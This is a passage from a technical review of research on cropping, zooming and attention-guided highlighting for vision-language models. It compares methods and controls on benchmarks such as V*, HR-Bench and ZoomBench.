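ActiveScope averaged 4.7 model calls per question on V*, compared with 33 for ZoomEye, but its total time was only slightly shorter, at 24 minutes compared with 27. This is probably because its attention maps require passes over the full-size photograph, while most of ZoomEye's calls process smaller views.

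The same experiments show that the effect of cropping depends on the source of the box. Cropping by the coordinates that Qwen3-VL-4B wrote lowered its accuracy on V* from 89.5% to 84.9%. On documents, however, Hu and colleagues found that written coordinates guided cropping better than ViCrop's attention did, so neither source is always better.

### Controls for the region, the rescaling and the extra call

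An improvement after cropping doesn't prove that the chosen region was responsible, because the model also gets a second attempt at the question and an image at a different scale. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal et al., 2026) tested these alternative explanations on MIMO-Bench, a benchmark of crowded scenes where the average target has 47.7 other objects of the same kind around it. A typical question asks about one attribute of an object that takes a long description to identify, such as a particular bottle on a particular shelf.

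In their cropping procedure, the model writes the coordinates of the region it needs in one call, then answers from that region alone in a second call. The procedure doesn't use attention, but the same alternative explanations apply to attention-guided crops. As a control, they kept both calls but gave the model the full image again in the second one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

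| Model | With the chosen crop | Second call, no crop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | +5.5 | +2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +11.8 | +3.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | +16.9 | −1.5 |

The average gain from a second call was 6.4 points with the crop and 1.3 without it. Mundra and colleagues conclude that the second call alone doesn't explain the benefit. This holds for the larger InternVL models, but for the two Qwen models the crop had no clear benefit beyond that of the second call.

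They also cropped at fixed and random positions. Windows of 512 by 512 pixels lowered accuracy by 5.3 points at a fixed position and 8.7 at a random one. Windows of 1024 by 1024 changed it by a point or less. But the larger window is a weak control, because the benchmark's computer-generated images are 1024 by 1024 and fit entirely inside it.

The random crops did harm here because they replaced the full image. Accuracy was 49.0% when a random 512-pixel window included the target and 31.3% when it didn't. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score about 34%, so a model that receives only the wrong region does no better than guessing. In the test by Xie and colleagues, the model kept the full image, and random crops made almost no difference.

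Accuracy was also higher when the models chose better crops. It averaged 38.6% when the crop's IoU with the target's box was below 0.25, about the same as with the full image, and 48.6% when the IoU was above 0.75. Some of this difference may be because objects that are easy to box are also easy to recognize.

Enlarging the target doesn't seem necessary to improve accuracy in these scenes. When the researchers grayed out everything outside a 512-pixel window around the target, without enlarging anything, accuracy rose by an average of 11.1 points across five models.

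### Do models trained to zoom use their crops?

Some models learn to zoom during training. Midway through their reasoning, they write the coordinates of a box, receive the crop, and continue reasoning. DeepEyes learned this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, such as correct answers, while CoF-sft learned it by imitating worked examples.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, noticed that DeepEyes often reaches an answer before it crops. To test whether the crops matter, they replaced them with random noise or with crops around the true target. They ran the test with the full image limited to 16,384 visual tokens, which preserves most details, and to 1,024, which blurs many of them. The crops always came from the original photograph. Accuracy is in percent, and the HR-Bench scores use only one of the four option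 orders.

| Model | Token limit | Crop shown | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | Its own | 85.9 | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | Noise | 85.4 | 75.5 | 68.5 |
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | True target | 87.5 | 74.0 | 69.5 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | Its own | 88.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | Noise | 82.2 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | True target | 89.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
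| DeepEyes | 1,024 | Its own | 75.9 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 | Noise | 74.8 | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 | True target | 77.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | Its own | 72.8 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | Noise | 68.1 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | True target | 83.8 | 71.0 | 65.5 |

With the larger budget, DeepEyes did about as well with noise as with its own crops, so it must have been answering almost entirely from the full image. Even with the smaller budget, noise lowered its scores by only 1.1 to 4.0 points, and a crop of the true target raised its V* score by only 1.6 points.

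The effects on CoF-sft do not appear small, although Zhao and colleagues describe them that way for both models. Noise lowered CoF-sft's V* score by 6.3 points (12 questions) at the larger budget, and the true crop raised it by 11.0 points at the smaller budget. CoF-sft can evidently use a good crop, but it often chooses the wrong region when its view of the full image is blurred.

The test may also understate how much a crop helps when a model uses one, because zooming is optional for the models and replacing the crop has no effect on questions where they don't zoom.

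The researchers blame the way these models are trained. During training, the crop comes from an image the model already sees at full resolution, so it adds no detail and the model has little reason to rely on it. They instead shrink each training image until the model's answer changes, but still take crops from the original. After this training, replacing a true crop with noise lowered the score by 11.0 points on V* and 18.5 on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 3.2 and 4.5 for a model trained the usual way.

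A second round of training rewarded accurate crops on 256 questions that the researchers had marked with boxes by hand. The final model scored 72.1% on HR-Bench 8K with 1,024 tokens for the full image and took 2.8 seconds per question. DeepEyes scored 69.5% with 16,384 tokens and took 12.4 seconds.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool

Training a model to zoom could also make it better at answering without zooming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated this effect from the benefit of the zoom tool itself by testing models with and without the tool throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with the tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had.

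Let G be accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it. Then

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in G

Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 55% to 62% with it. The tool's advantage, G, falls from 5 to 2 points, so the 7-point gain with the tool combines a 10-point gain without it and a 3-point drop in G. The researchers ignore the signs and compute the tool's share of the total movement, here 3 / (10 + 3) = 0.23. They compute this share over the whole course of training, after putting the six benchmarks on a common scale.

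The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, but these are not the fractions of the improvement that zooming produced. For Qwen3-VL the change in G was negative, as in the example, so the tool's advantage shrank as the model got better without it.

When the models answered without zooming, the same training worked about as well without the tool as with it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Practice at zooming therefore doesn't seem to have taught the models to read the full image any better than ordinary practice at answering did.

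Giving a model the tool can correct some answers and spoil others. Training mainly reduced the number it spoiled. Even the description of the tool in the prompt can be a distraction. When the researchers included the description but blocked the tool, average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. (These low baselines suggest that the test used the models before training.)

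Qwen2.5-VL's remaining errors give the most informative evidence on finding versus reading. On three benchmarks, there were 370 questions that it got wrong without the zoom tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool. It didn't zoom at all on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have zoomed on 82.

They also examined the 99 questions where the model zoomed but still answered incorrectly. In 52, it cropped the wrong region. In 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer. In the other 10, the crop showed the right place, but the target was still too small or unclear. The model had therefore found the right region in nearly half of these failures.

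### How much room is left

The table compares scores, in percent, with and without zooming. Zhao and colleagues trained the last model to zoom, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Method | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | No crop | 68.6 | 65.6 | 56.3 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | ActiveScope | 80.6 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No crop | 89.5 | 76.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | ViCrop | 89.0 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
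| Qwen3-VL-4B | ZoomEye | 93.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | ActiveScope | 96.3 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | No crop | 86.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | ActiveScope | 89.8 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | Trained zooming | 89.5 | 76.4 | 75.4 |

Training-free cropping can match trained zooming on these benchmarks, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the underlying models differ. The choice of method matters more as the models improve. ViCrop lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on all three benchmarks, by almost 7 points on HR-Bench 4K, while ActiveScope raised all three.

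V* can measure little further progress, because Qwen3-VL-4B with ActiveScope gets only seven questions wrong and people get about two wrong. HR-Bench 8K has more room, since people score 87% and the best result so far in this literature is 79.5%, from Bayesian Visual Search with Qwen3-VL-8B. But better crops of single objects can't close that gap alone. If ActiveScope with Qwen3-VL-4B answered every single-object question correctly and did no better on the rest, its average would rise only to about 80%.

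These open models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But Vohra and Xu's tests with added tiles showed that newer commercial models still benefit from closer views of large photographs.

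## What a second look adds: pixels, tokens or isolation

A zoom changes several things at once. The enlarged crop may contain pixels that the first pass discarded. It also spreads the target over more visual tokens, leaves out most of the background, and makes the model process the target a second time. Any of these four changes could explain why a zoom corrects a wrong answer, and researchers have argued for each of them.

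### Four explanations for a successful zoom

The most obvious explanation is that the first pass lost the pixels. In Vohra and Xu's example, a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. Adding tiles raised accuracy by 17.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on photographs that the service had shrunk, and by 5.3 and 12.2 points on photographs it passed on at full size. Lost pixels seem to matter a good deal for Sonnet, but they can't explain the gains on full-size photographs.

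Another possibility is that the pixels survive but the target gets too few tokens. Shi and colleagues, in their study of symbols in drawings, count the tokens that a target spans per side:

S = m · s / t

where m is the target's size in pixels, s is the factor by which resizing changes the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. On a drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, a symbol 74 pixels wide shrinks to about 13 pixels. With tokens 32 pixels wide, S is 0.4. To find half of the targets, the models needed an S of anywhere from less than 0.3 to 1.28. Enlarging an image that has already shrunk raises S without adding any information, but a model may still use the same pixels better when they cover more tokens.

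According to *HiDe*, zooming works mainly because it removes the background, which otherwise interferes with the answer.

The last explanation is that the model's tokens already contain the evidence, but the model doesn't use it. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target's tokens are highly informative in the model's intermediate layers. Its method selects those tokens and passes them on without encoding the image again.

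### The evidence for background interference

*HiDe* tested its explanation on V*. Its main settings allow up to 16,384 tokens per image, enough for Qwen2.5-VL to receive a V* photograph at full size. Enlarging the whole photograph didn't reliably help Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about two objects. The researchers then gradually hid the area outside the target, in 100 steps, without changing the image size. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose as they hid more of the background. It rose further when they trimmed the blank areas, and fell when they added blank space. They conclude that the background interferes both through what it shows and through the number of tokens it takes up.

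The masking result is convincing up to a point, and it agrees with the gain Tao and colleagues found when they blacked out the surroundings. But a mask also marks the target's location, which an outline would do without removing anything.

The enlargement result is weaker evidence. Doubling each side of a photograph gives a street sign four times as many tokens, but it does the same for the rest of the image. The harm from the extra background tokens could cancel out any benefit from the extra tokens on the sign.

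In a larger test of whole-image enlargement, *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) enlarged the images for 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks by factors of 1.5 to 6, without adding detail. Several models improved at 1.5 and got worse at larger factors, while others were already worse at 1.5. Schild and de Melo also placed images on a larger white canvas. This lowered accuracy by no more than 10% and barely affected models that accept images at their original size. Adding white space in only one direction added fewer tokens but did more harm, probably because it gave the image unusual proportions. Blank tokens therefore seem less harmful than *HiDe* suggests, at least on questions that mostly don't depend on tiny details.

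The result is different with real content. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one call to GPT-5.6, keeping the number of tokens per symbol the same, the share of symbols the model found fell from 77% to 47%.

*HiDe* also bases a training-free cropping method on its explanation. The method takes the attention from each important word in the question, subtracts the pattern produced by a generic search prompt, and draws boxes around the areas where attention remains strong. Like Bayesian Visual Search, it then closes the gaps between the boxes while keeping their arrangement. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V*, in percent, when given the photograph and different versions of the selected regions.

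| Added to the photograph | One object | Two objects | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Regions placed one after another | 94.8 | 73.7 | 86.4 |
| Copy with the background masked | 87.8 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Regions in their arrangement, padded to full size | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Regions in their arrangement, gaps removed | 94.8 | 88.2 | 92.1 |

Masking alone led to 14 more correct answers out of 191. Placing the regions one after another lowered accuracy on questions about two objects because it destroyed the regions' arrangement.

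Removing the gaps raised accuracy by 7 points on questions about one object but did not raise it on questions about two. *HiDe* attributes the gain to the reduction in redundant tokens. However, its settings enlarge any image under 256 tokens, or about 448 by 448 pixels. A compact image of a single small object would often fall below this limit, but the padded version never would. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from enlargement, which the experiment was meant to rule out.

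The method's boxes are also loose. On average they contained 91% of the target's area, compared with 66% for ViCrop's, but the target filled only about 9% of their area. Even with so much background, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 73.1% to 83.9%, above the 79.5% that Bayesian Visual Search reached with the same model.

### Eight second looks at the same failure

We can't tell from average scores which explanation is right, because different failures may have different causes. Ge and colleagues therefore tried several remedies on each failure. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on V* and ZoomBench, and also ran the two Qwen models on 1,000 questions from TextVQA.

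They also varied the pixel budget of the first pass. The smallest budget left a typical image with 1/17 of its original pixels, or about a quarter of its width and height. At this budget, a V* photograph of 2246 by 1582 pixels shrinks to about 545 by 384, and a 60-pixel sign shrinks to about 15 pixels. Larger budgets left a quarter of the original pixels or, for the Qwen models, the full image.

For each model and budget, they collected the questions that the model got wrong from the whole image but right when an oracle crop was added, then dropped those that a crop of a random region also fixed. This left 2,753 failures, with a question counted once for each model and budget at which it qualified. They then gave the model eight different second looks at each failure.

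| Second look | What the model receives | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | The first-pass image, followed by the target's saved tokens | Reuse |
| Target tokens alone, new positions | Only the target's saved tokens, treated as a new image | Reuse |
| Target tokens alone, old positions | Only the target's saved tokens, in their original positions | Reuse |
| Masked background | The first-pass image with one color everywhere except the target | Isolation |
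| Small crop | The first-pass image, plus the target cut from it at the same size | Isolation |
| Small crop from the original | The first-pass image, plus the target cut from the original and shrunk to the same size | Control |
| Enlarged crop | The first-pass image, plus the target cut from it and enlarged | Enlargement |
| Enlarged crop from the original | The first-pass image, plus the oracle crop | New pixels |

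The saved tokens are the ones that the language model received in the first pass, so reuse doesn't require the vision encoder to run again. Both enlarged crops have the same dimensions and the same number of tokens. They differ only in whether their pixels come from the shrunken image or the original, which makes their comparison the most important one in the experiment. (The paper's name for enlargement is re-tokenization.)

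How much a crop enlarges the target depends on the number of tokens. If the target's region covers n tokens in the first pass and K tokens in the crop, the magnification per side is

m = √(K / n)

In the paper's example, the first pass encodes an image of 448 by 448 pixels as a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. The region around the target covers 3 by 3 tokens, so n is 9 and the region is 84 pixels wide. Rendering it with 256 tokens gives m = √(256 / 9) ≈ 5.3, which enlarges its width from 84 to 448 pixels.

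Three failures of Qwen2.5-VL on V* show what the remedies do. In a question about a purple bag, the purple was visible in the small crop, but the model named the color correctly only after the same pixels were enlarged. For a question about a dog, the small crop was enough. The model called a spider on a sail a bird with every remedy except new pixels.

### Shams and the cheapest remedy

A second look can change an answer by chance, just because the prompt is different. Each second look therefore has a sham control, which applies the same operation to a random region of the same size. If the sham also corrects the answer, the correction doesn't count as evidence for the remedy being tested.

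Ge and colleagues also exclude lucky answers by requiring the correct option to be more probable than all the others combined:

ln p(correct) − ln Σ p(other options) > 0

Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model would choose the correct option, but its log-odds are ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so by this measure the second look hasn't fixed the failure.

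They then assign each failure to the least demanding remedy that fixes it while its sham does not. From least to most demanding, the remedies are reuse, isolation, enlargement and new pixels. If masking the background and enlarging the target both fix a failure, it counts under isolation, unless the masking sham also fixes it, in which case it counts under enlargement.

The labels are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated all the shams with new random regions, 95% of the failures on V* and ZoomBench and 99% of those on TextVQA kept their label.

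### Most of the failures didn't need new pixels

The first pass discarded about 94% of the original image's pixels. Enlarging the pixels that the model had already received still fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, while the shams fixed 1% to 3%. The model evidently had the information it needed in most of these cases.

The next table shows the percentage of failures that each second look fixed, with the result for its sham in parentheses. It combines V* and ZoomBench for all first passes with at most half the pixels of the original.

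| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| Target tokens alone, new positions | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| Target tokens alone, old positions | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| Masked background | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Small crop | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Small crop from the original | 20 (1) | 27 (4) | 22 (2) |
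| Enlarged crop | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

The small and enlarged crops contain the same pixels, but the enlarged crop fixed two to three times as many failures. Cropping from the original image made almost no difference at the small size, because shrinking the crop removes the extra detail.

The sham controls matter most when the second look removes the rest of the image. Showing the model only the tokens of a random region fixed up to 16% of the failures, presumably because the model guessed again and was sometimes right. Such lucky guesses could account for more than half of the apparent success of showing only the target's tokens.

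Repeating the target's tokens after the full image did very little. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that models fail to use the tokens they have. It doesn't rule out methods such as *Thinking Once Is Enough*, which use tokens from intermediate layers, which the model has processed further.

The results at full resolution separately support enlargement, because a crop from the original adds no new pixels there but still raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V* by 11 and 15 points.

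### How the budget reconciles the explanations

The share of failures that required new pixels depended strongly on how far the first pass had shrunk the image. The table gives the percentage of failures assigned to each remedy, averaged over the models. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Benchmark | Reduction in pixels | Reuse | Isolation | Enlargement | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
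| V* | 17 times | 13 | 22 | 42 | 23 |
| V* | 4 times | 24 | 29 | 35 | 12 |
| ZoomBench | 17 times | 12 | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| ZoomBench | 4 times | 23 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| TextVQA | 17 times | 5 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| TextVQA | 4 times | 17 | 20 | 41 | 23 |

New pixels were necessary to correct 23% to 50% of the failures at the smallest budget, and 12% to 23% at 4 times fewer pixels than the original. For InternVL3 on V*, at 2.8 times fewer pixels, new pixels were not necessary for any of the 42 failures. Reuse and isolation together accounted for 71% of them.

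This explains much of the disagreement. *HiDe* studied photographs at full size, where no pixels were missing and the background could have a larger effect. Studies of severely shrunken images are more likely to find that the detail is gone. When the shrinking is moderate, enlarging part of the image the model already has often works best. According to Ge and colleagues, *Dragonfly*, a 2024 training study, found that crops from an image already shrunk to 336 pixels gave most of the benefit of crops from the original.

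A statistical model separated the effect of the pixel budget from that of target size. Each doubling of the reduction in pixels multiplied the odds that a failure needed new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. Going from a 4-fold to a 17-fold reduction is about two doublings. If 12% of failures need new pixels at 4-fold, the odds are 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.14. Multiplying by 1.6 twice raises the odds to 0.35, or about 26% of failures, close to the 23% observed on V*.

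The effect holds among questions that the same model failed at both budgets. V* and ZoomBench had 304 such failures, and the share that needed new pixels fell from 45% to 16% as the budget increased. Of the 304, 93 moved from new pixels to a less demanding remedy, and only 5 moved the other way.

Enlargement was the least demanding remedy for 42% of the failures in which the target covered less than half a token, compared with 27% of those in which it covered more than eight tokens. On V* and ZoomBench, the need for new pixels did not increase as targets got smaller.

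The four remedies don't match the four explanations exactly, however, because Ge and colleagues sort each failure by the least demanding remedy that fixes it, not by mechanism. Keeping only the target's tokens counts as reuse, although it also hides the background from the language model. The small crop counts as isolation, although the model still receives the full image. The sorting also means that the table understates how many failures the other remedies can fix. On V* at the smallest budget, enlargement fixed 69% to 73% of the failures but was the least demanding successful remedy for only 38% to 45%.

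Larger commercial models also seem to differ in which parts of a zoom help them. Shi and colleagues had models search drawings and changed one part of the zoom at a time. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of targets found with the share of answers that are correct. Enlarging the symbols raised GPT-5.6's F1 by 0.11, while reducing the content of each view gave no significant gain. For Claude, using pixels from the original drawing raised F1 by 0.09.

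### How much enlargement a target needs

Ge and colleagues also tried magnifications of 1 to 32 times on the failures at the smallest budget. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right, including only targets small enough to test at every magnification up to 16 times. A magnification of about 4 times restores the target to its size in the original image.

| Magnification per side | V*, pixels already seen | V*, original pixels | TextVQA, pixels already seen | TextVQA, original pixels |
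|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 36 | 71 |
| 4 | 62 | 90 | 49 | 97 |
| 8 | 72 | 100 | 47 | 95 |
| 16 | 69 | 97 | 38 | 94 |

On V* and ZoomBench, enlarging the target came close to its full effect only at 6 to 12 times the first-pass size per side, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. With text, enlargement had nearly its full effect at 4 times. Very large text was harder to read, and the success rate fell by 16 to 18 points as enlargement went from 8 to 32 times.

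Even original pixels became more useful when enlarged beyond their natural size. Increasing the magnification from 4 to 8 times added no detail but fixed another 8 to 27 points' worth of failures on V* and ZoomBench. A cropping method that keeps a region at its original size may therefore miss part of the benefit. This could be one reason the re-look by Zhang, Martin and colleagues gained only 3.7 points with Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, where a tight, enlarged oracle crop gained 11 at full resolution.

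Lost pixels matter more for text than for objects, because letters differ by fine strokes, while a patch of color can stay visible after a lot of shrinking. But the 50% figure for TextVQA at the smallest budget is too high, because the experiment limited those crops to 64 tokens and enlarged the text only about 3 times. With larger crops, 27% to 35% of the text failures still needed new pixels, compared with 6% to 17% on V*.

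Across all three benchmarks, 68% to 94% of the failures at the smallest budget could be corrected by magnifying the existing pixels, without adding new ones. This range is optimistic for practical use because it counts a failure as corrected if any magnification worked, and a real system wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

The researchers suggest first enlarging the pixels the model has already seen, then fetching the original pixels only if the model gives its new answer a probability below 0.9. On V* and ZoomBench at the smallest budget, this kept 81% to 98% of the corrections and fetched original pixels for 36% to 68% of the failures. But most systems already have the original photograph, and a crop from it uses no more tokens than a crop from the shrunken version. Always cropping from the original keeps every correction with one extra encoding, while the two-step policy averages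 1.36 to 1.68 extra encodings. The policy makes sense mainly where original pixels are hard to obtain, for example over a slow connection.

### Finding tolerates more compression than reading

Oracle crops don't test whether the model can find the region itself. In *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-Grained MLLM Perception*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested finding and reading separately with Qwen3.5-4B on ZoomBench. The model first output a box around the evidence, then answered from a crop of that box. The researchers selected 238 questions that the model answered correctly this way at full resolution but couldn't confidently answer from the text alone.

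To test how well the model finds a detail, they shrank the whole image, had the model write a new box, and cut the crop from the original image. To test how well it reads the detail, they kept the first box and shrank the crop. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model still answered correctly. In the middle column of results, the crop never exceeded 128 tokens.

| Reduction in tokens | Finding | Finding, limited crop | Reading |
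|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 93.7 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| 4 times | 91.2 | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| 9 times | 84.0 | 84.7 | 59.2 |
| 100 times | 76.9 | 55.0 | 44.5 |

For the same loss of accuracy, finding tolerated about 3 to 4 times more compression than reading.

As the image shrank, the model located the evidence less precisely and wrote larger boxes. At 36 times fewer tokens, the boxes typically covered 7.4 times the area of the original ones. Their median overlap (IoU) with the original box fell to 0.11, but they usually contained all of the marked evidence. A larger box also yields a larger crop when the crop's tokens aren't limited, which explains why the two results for finding differ so much at 100 times fewer tokens. With the limited crop, finding still had an 18-point advantage over reading at 36 times fewer tokens.

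The selection also favors finding, because the test included only questions where the model's own box had worked at full resolution. The result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and Shi and colleagues don't present it as a general law.

They used it to design a small network that chooses a region from a coarse image, leaving most of the tokens for the enlarged view. The network requires training, but the vision-language model doesn't change. With the network and the full image limited to 576 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored over 3 points higher than it did without the network at up to 4,096 tokens, while using about a quarter of the tokens.

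### When the model has to find the region itself

Ge and colleagues asked their three models to write boxes too, and the results were much worse. At the smallest budget, the boxes covered the center of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. Qwen2.5-VL gave no box for 38% of the V* questions, and InternVL3 tended to write large boxes that fitted the target poorly.

When the researchers repeated the second looks with these boxes, 33% to 78% of the failures at the smallest budget were not fixed by any remedy. They conclude that finding the region is the larger obstacle when the first pass is this coarse. The difference from the compression test is less surprising given that the models had already failed these questions and that all three are from older families than Qwen3.5-4B.

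Attention also has trouble with coarse images, though poor written boxes don't prove that it would do equally badly. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B limited to 512 tokens, *HiDe* raised accuracy on V* from 59.7% to 73.3%. Oracle crops brought the same model to 92.1% even with a first pass of about 250 tokens. The scoring rules differ slightly, but the gap of nearly 20 points suggests that attention often misses the target at this resolution.

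### What a perfect crop leaves wrong, and what it spoils

An oracle crop fixes the 2,753 failures by definition, but many others remain. On ZoomBench at the smallest budget, the crop raised accuracy from 22% to 39% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 34% to 47% for Qwen3-VL, and from 35% to 45% for InternVL3. Even with an enlarged view of the right place, the models answered more than half of the questions wrongly or without confidence. Better localization or more pixels probably won't fix most of these. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may well do better with the same crops.

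An oracle crop also made the answer worse for 2% to 4% of questions on V* and TextVQA and 3% to 6% on ZoomBench, depending on the model and budget. These figures include answers that remained correct but became less probable than the alternatives combined.

The balance of corrected to spoiled answers was worst on TextVQA at full resolution, where the models could already read most of the text. The crop corrected 21 answers and spoiled 30 for Qwen2.5-VL, and corrected 19 and spoiled 39 for Qwen3-VL. Overall accuracy still rose by 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and stayed flat for Qwen3-VL, but corrected and spoiled answers are counted by slightly different rules.

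## Evidence that is attended to but not used

Some wrong answers may have little to do with resolution. A model could attend to the right place, take in the detail there, and still give a different answer because something else influences the answer more. *Seeing but Not Believing* argues that this is common. Its training-free remedy darkens the rest of the image instead of enlarging the target.

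### Attention by layer

The first analysis measured how attention shifts across layers. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens receive less attention than text tokens at every layer, but their share grows in later layers. In the example images, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly, while layers 16 to 26 concentrate it on a few small areas that match the evidence.

They then used the evidence boxes in Visual CoT to compare attention for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, evidence tokens received much more attention than other image tokens, even when the answer was wrong. This result is consistent with the attention ratio and has the same limits.

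In one error case, a model reading about a Logitech product adds the words "nano receiver", which appear nowhere in the image. The researchers suspect this happens because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in training text. They also compare the problem to language models ignoring retrieved documents, but they don't test either explanation.

### Darkening the rest of the image

The method has five steps:

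1. Choose the layers, once per model. On about 100 TextVQA examples, the researchers measure by AUC how well each layer's attention separates evidence patches from the rest, and keep the best 10% of layers.
2. Average the attention maps of these layers for the question at hand.
3. Remove isolated spikes. If a patch has more than ten times the value of its highest neighbor, it gets the average of its neighbors instead.
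4. Blur the map over a distance of about half the image's shorter side.
5. Darken the image according to the map, and ask the question again.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen layers are 14, 15, 17 and 19, including the one ViCrop uses. Their average AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. The researchers attribute the spikes to patches that look like evidence but aren't. Attention sinks would also produce spikes, and step 3 would remove any isolated sink.

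The darkening follows the formula

new pixel = (α + (1 − α) · e) · old pixel

where e is the value of the map at that pixel, close to 1 on the evidence and close to 0 far from it, and α is 0.5. A pixel with a brightness of 200 keeps it where e is 1, drops to 120 where e is 0.2, and drops to 100 where e is 0. Because the blur is so wide, the bright area around a small target probably includes a good deal of its surroundings.

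The tests covered eight models and four sets of questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, rose by 5.67 points on average. Gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. In the ablations, the full method scored 73.4%. The score fell to 70.9% without spike removal, to 71.0% with all layers instead of the best ones, and to 68.3% without the blur.

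Four of the eight models, those in the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, were given darkened images made with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention because extracting their own used too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, therefore doesn't show whether its own attention was in the right place. The other four models still gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on using another model's attention.

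### What the gain proves

A darkened image has as many pixels and tokens as the original, so neither new detail nor magnification can explain the improvement. The gain shows that the original pixels were sufficient, but the original visual tokens may not have been, because the vision encoder processes the darkened image afresh and the vector it computes for one patch depends on the other patches. Ge and colleagues repeated the target's saved tokens after the image, which fixed less than a tenth of the failures.

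The method may also work by removing distraction, as masking the background does. Its second prompt also tells the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, which the original prompt doesn't. Answers in these datasets are mostly words copied from the image, and exact match gives no credit for an answer with an extra word, so this instruction could raise the score by itself. In the researchers' tests, a prompt that told models to focus on the relevant evidence added only 0.1 points on average, but it lacked the instruction about words.

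Another of the paper's baselines uses no attention map. The model describes the image, then answers with the description added to the prompt. This gained 3.6 points on average, well over half the gain from highlighting. The paper has no control that highlights a random region with the same prompt, which would have shown how much the location matters.

### Answers from memory

If a model answers from prior knowledge instead of the image, its mistakes should be answers that are usually true. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,392 images in seven categories. Most show familiar things with a small alteration, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes.

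Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered images. On the altered set, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were ones that would normally be right. The 17.05% average overstates how well they counted, because one category consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would be right half the time. The average for the other six categories is 11.4%. On altered animals, the models were right 2.12% of the time, while people who saw the images for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

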